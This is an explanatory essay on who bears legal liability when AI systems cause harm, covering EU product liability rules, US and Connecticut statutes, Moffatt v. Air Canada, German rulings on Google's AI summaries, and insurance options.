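Suppose a hospital uses a program to look for tumours in scans. The program misses a tumour in a patient called Clara, and the cancer spreads before a doctor finds it. Clara cannot tell from the program's output why it failed, and even its developer may be unable to explain why a neural network produced a particular result. One company may have built the underlying model, another may have labelled the training scans, and the hospital may have set the threshold for a warning, so each can blame the others. If nobody recorded which version of the program ran that day and what score it produced, Clara cannot reconstruct the error. Investigators were able to reconstruct what went wrong in the Tempe crash, but they worked for a federal agency and had the car's data.

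Causation can be hard to prove even if everyone accepts that the program was faulty. Suppose a sound version would miss the tumours of 6 in every 100 such patients, and the faulty version misses those 6 and 4 more. Nobody can tell which patients are the extra four. If r₀ is the sound version's miss rate and r₁ the faulty version's, the chance that the fault harmed any one of the missed patients is

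(r₁ − r₀)/r₁

or 40 per cent. Courts in the United States and Canada generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so all ten patients could lose although the fault harmed four of them. If a sound version would have missed only 2 in 100, the chance would be 80 per cent and all ten could win. Courts in some European countries demand a higher degree of probability, and there even 80 per cent might not be enough.

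### Negligence and strict liability compared

In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. A party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If B is the cost, P the probability of the harm and L its size, the precaution is necessary when

B < P × L

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend €100,000 a year on extra tests that would cut the expected harm from its program from €500,000 to €200,000. Skipping the tests would be negligent because they cost less than the €300,000 of harm they would prevent. If the developer runs them, it owes nothing under negligence law, and patients bear the remaining €200,000. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that remaining harm if defects in the program caused it.

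A rational developer would run the tests under either rule. But under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show what a careful developer would have done, which takes expert knowledge that few patients have. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of.

American product liability is often less than fully strict. When a claim concerns a product's design, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, so courts consider much of what they would in a negligence case. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in May 2025, but only for defects in the app itself and not for the ideas its chatbot expressed.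 The families suing over GPT-4o in California also face the question of whether software is a product.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and defines software as a product. This includes AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or over the internet. Information does not count as a product, so a publisher is not strictly liable for a mistake in an e-book. It is unclear how this distinction applies to a chatbot's harmful advice. The developer could argue that the advice is information, while the claimant could argue that a program that gives such advice is defective.

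Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including foreseeable lapses of concentration, and any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such behaviour, but the directive makes the manufacturer pay whether or not it deserves blame.

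Clara could sue the developer, any company that sold the program under its own name, and the maker of a defective component such as the underlying model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she could also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If Clara cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, she could ask a distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does not do so within a month.

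If several companies are liable, Clara can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. A company must still pay in full if someone else, such as a radiologist, also made a mistake, but a court can reduce the award if Clara herself was at fault. Under such a rule, the victims of the Florida Autopilot crash could have claimed all $129 million of their compensation from Tesla instead of only a third of it.

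The directive does not list a hospital that only uses the program as a liable party, so Clara would have to sue it for negligence under national law. But a hospital that substantially modifies the program, for instance by retraining it in a way that creates new risks, can count as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

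Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by December 9, 2026. Germany's new law applies from that day and covers apps, AI systems and loss of data, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and have to use existing national law. Products already on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules in every member state. However, a program that changes substantially, through an update or continued learning, counts as a new product from that moment, so frequently updated software may soon come under the new law.

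### Disclosure and presumptions

Clara must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If she does, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It may have to compile new documents from its records, and a court can order it to present complicated material in an understandable form. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. They should also respect legal privilege, so a company might still be able to withhold bias tests that its lawyers had curated, as Workday's had.

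The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but European Union law requires national courts to presume some of these elements in certain situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer does not disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
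| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last is the most important for AI, because the directive gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. Clara would not have to explain how the program works to show that proof is excessively difficult. If a fault accounted for 80 per cent of the missed tumours, it would presumably be a "likely" cause even in a country that normally requires stronger proof. At 40 per cent, this is uncertain. The directive gives no number, so courts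 in different countries may apply different thresholds.

### The developer's defences

A manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that released a harmful update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, could not avoid liability by showing that the original version was not defective.

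A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer's own ignorance is no excuse. The maker of the carefully tested driverless car imagined in the previous section would have to prove that no available method could have revealed the fault. Member states can abolish this defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest, so the same accident could lead to compensation in one country and none in another.

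### A patient and a job applicant

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses for work. Clara could recover her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain if her country's law allows it. She would have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. Her right to sue would normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

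A patient whom a program like Impact Pro failed to flag for extra care would have a weaker case. She would have to show that the lack of care made her ill, and the vendor could reply, as UnitedHealth did, that the program predicted costs accurately.

A biased program rejects Daniel, a job applicant, and he loses the salary he would have earned. According to the directive's preamble, neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough for liability, so he gets nothing under the directive even if he can prove the bias. If the rejection led to medically recognised depression, he could claim for that, but he would have to persuade a court that the hiring program's bias made it unsafe.

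The same limit applies to AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive makes sellers of such agents liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Dutch parents and Australian welfare recipients also lost mostly money.

The limit exists because strict liability for every financial loss could expose a software company to claims from everyone whose business a fault disrupted, and because other laws already prohibit discrimination. Daniel can sue the employer under EU equality law, and if he establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it. But he may be unable to get those facts. Unlike Clara, he can't use the directive's disclosure rule. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice also held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whether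 the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to provide any information can count against the employer.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the delayed AI Act

The European Commission proposed another law in September 2022 that would have helped with claims like Daniel's. The AI Liability Directive covered negligence and other fault-based claims, for any kind of damage that national law recognises, including discrimination. Courts could have ordered the developers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed that a company that refused had breached its duty of care.

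The proposal would also have required courts to presume causation in some cases. Suppose Daniel proved that a developer had unlawfully failed to check its training data, that this had probably influenced his score, and that the score had led to his rejection. The court would then have presumed that the failure caused the score. He would still have had to prove the failure itself, so the duty to disclose evidence mattered more.

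In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted one parliamentary committee's opinion, had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that dropping it would leave liability to 27 national systems and benefit large technology companies. The claim that other laws were enough is more convincing for people like Clara than for Daniel, because the product liability rules do not cover his loss and the AI Act gives him no right to compensation.

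The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI, could still help him indirectly. It classifies hiring software as high-risk and will require developers to examine their training data for bias and design their systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. These duties were to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. They also moved the date for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

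The delay also weakens the product liability rules. A court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, for example by lacking a legally required way to record its operation. Until the AI Act's duties apply, claimants have to rely on whatever other safety rules cover the product.

### California and Connecticut rule out a defence

Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The concern behind it is a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. Courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability and blame when a system behaves unpredictably, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

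AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. The claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. A carmaker, for example, could blame an inattentive driver. Even supporters described the change as modest in their letter to the governor, published by the University of San Diego (2025), calling it a clarification of "what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

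A developer cannot argue that its chatbot acted on its own, but it can apparently argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the chatbot did. These arguments may also be hard to separate, because for a system that learns, both may rest on the same evidence. Much will depend on whether judges expect a company to foresee the exact error or only the kind of error, which Uber did foresee.

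Under Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026, employers cannot blame AI for discrimination, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* explains that courts may still consider whether an employer tested for bias or made similar efforts. This gives employers a reason to test their software and to show the court the results if they want credit for the tests.

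From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must also tell applicants what kinds of personal data a tool analyses, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. Employers may withhold trade secrets if they notify the applicant and state the legal basis, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. A rejected applicant who receives no notice can still sue for discrimination, but may never learn that a program assessed her.

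### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence without any special law on AI. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy, set out on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel.

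In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

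Moffatt won by proving the elements of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information. Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

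Air Canada also provided no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight before taxes and charges. The EU directive's presumption against companies that fail to disclose evidence follows similar reasoning. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

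A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and Moffatt had an unusually simple case, with a screenshot of the answer and a published policy that contradicted it. Still, ordinary negligence law covered the loss, which the EU's new product liability rules would not have covered because it was purely financial.

### Google's AI search summaries

In January 2026, Google showed an AI-written summary to people who searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google itself had suggested. The summary answered "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The software had confused the publisher with other companies.

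LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), a ruling by a regional court in Munich, held Google directly responsible for AI summaries of search results. Google argued that it merely displayed information from other websites and so had to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement because the AI had evaluated the search results and arranged its conclusions in its own words, and above all because the summary contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google had chosen to offer the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

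Google also argued that users know they must check AI answers and can follow the links to do so. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every source.

The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false claim that took investigation to disprove. Judge Lin raised a similar concern about hiring software when she asked who would be liable if a vendor's tool secretly discriminated.

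The publisher won only an interim order that forbids Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publisher did not have to prove that Google was at fault, but it received no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

German courts disagree on this point. Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) rejected a perfume company's request for an order over AI-generated content about imitation scents. The court regarded the AI answers as only a new format for search results, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. The rulings may differ partly because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than a company's reputation.

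In September 2026 a court in Aachen agreed with the Munich court. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction, suspension and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor complained the same day, but Google declined to act. The court found that Google could easily have checked the claims, and that its own AI would have identified them as false if given the doctor's objections. He obtained a court order within four weeks of discovering the error, but he knew about it only because a colleague had told him.

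### Strict liability, shared duties and compulsory insurance

Some reformers want strict liability to cover organisations that use AI as well as those that make it. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other losses, and to require them to carry insurance. The Commission proposed the two directives instead. One of them, since withdrawn, would have required it to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance after five years.

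Critics of strict liability, like the Chamber of Commerce in the Tesla case, object that it deters innovation. In the earlier example, even after careful testing, the developer's program causes €200,000 of harm a year. Suppose it also brings patients and hospitals €1 million in benefits each year, but earns the developer a profit of only €150,000. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose €50,000 a year and might withdraw a program that does far more good than harm.

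One reply to this objection is that the developer could raise its price, since hospitals and patients gain much more than the extra cost. Another is that somebody pays the €200,000 under either rule, and under negligence law it is the people who were injured. The objection is strongest when the main beneficiaries cannot pay, as with a free tool for poor patients. Then a public subsidy or compensation fund would be fairer than making the injured pay. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone.

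Insurance could spread the cost and guarantee that victims receive compensation, as compulsory motor insurance does. Insurers could also charge less for well-tested systems, which would reward caution. But thousands of customers may use the same program, and its errors can affect many of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1 per cent chance of a €1 million claim each year. It should expect to pay an average of €10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than €25 million in a year. If all the clinics use the same program and every claim comes from a shared fault, it has a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay €1 billion.

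A premium of €10,000 per clinic covers the average loss in both cases, but the insurer would need far larger reserves in the second. The insurer could limit how many customers of any one developer it covers, or pass part of the risk to other insurers. A legal cap on liability, like the one the European Parliament proposed, would also make the risk easier to insure, but victims would bear any loss above the cap. The product liability directive does not allow national law to cap what companies owe under it.

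Strict liability for users could also make small organisations pay for other people's mistakes. A clinic with five doctors cannot inspect a neural network or renegotiate a large vendor's contract. Supporters reply that the clinic could compensate the patient first and then recover the money from the developer. That works only if the clinic can afford to wait for the money and its contract does not waive the right to recover it.

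A fairer arrangement would give each party duties that match what it controls. The developer would test the model, state what it predicts and report known faults, while the clinic would use it for its intended purpose, keep records and act on complaints. Connecticut already requires developers of hiring software to give employers the information employers need to comply with SB 5. But divided duties make it harder for claimants to work out who failed. The law could avoid this by letting claimants recover full damages from any responsible company, as the EU directive does for manufacturers, and by banning contracts that shift a developer's share of the liability onto a small customer.
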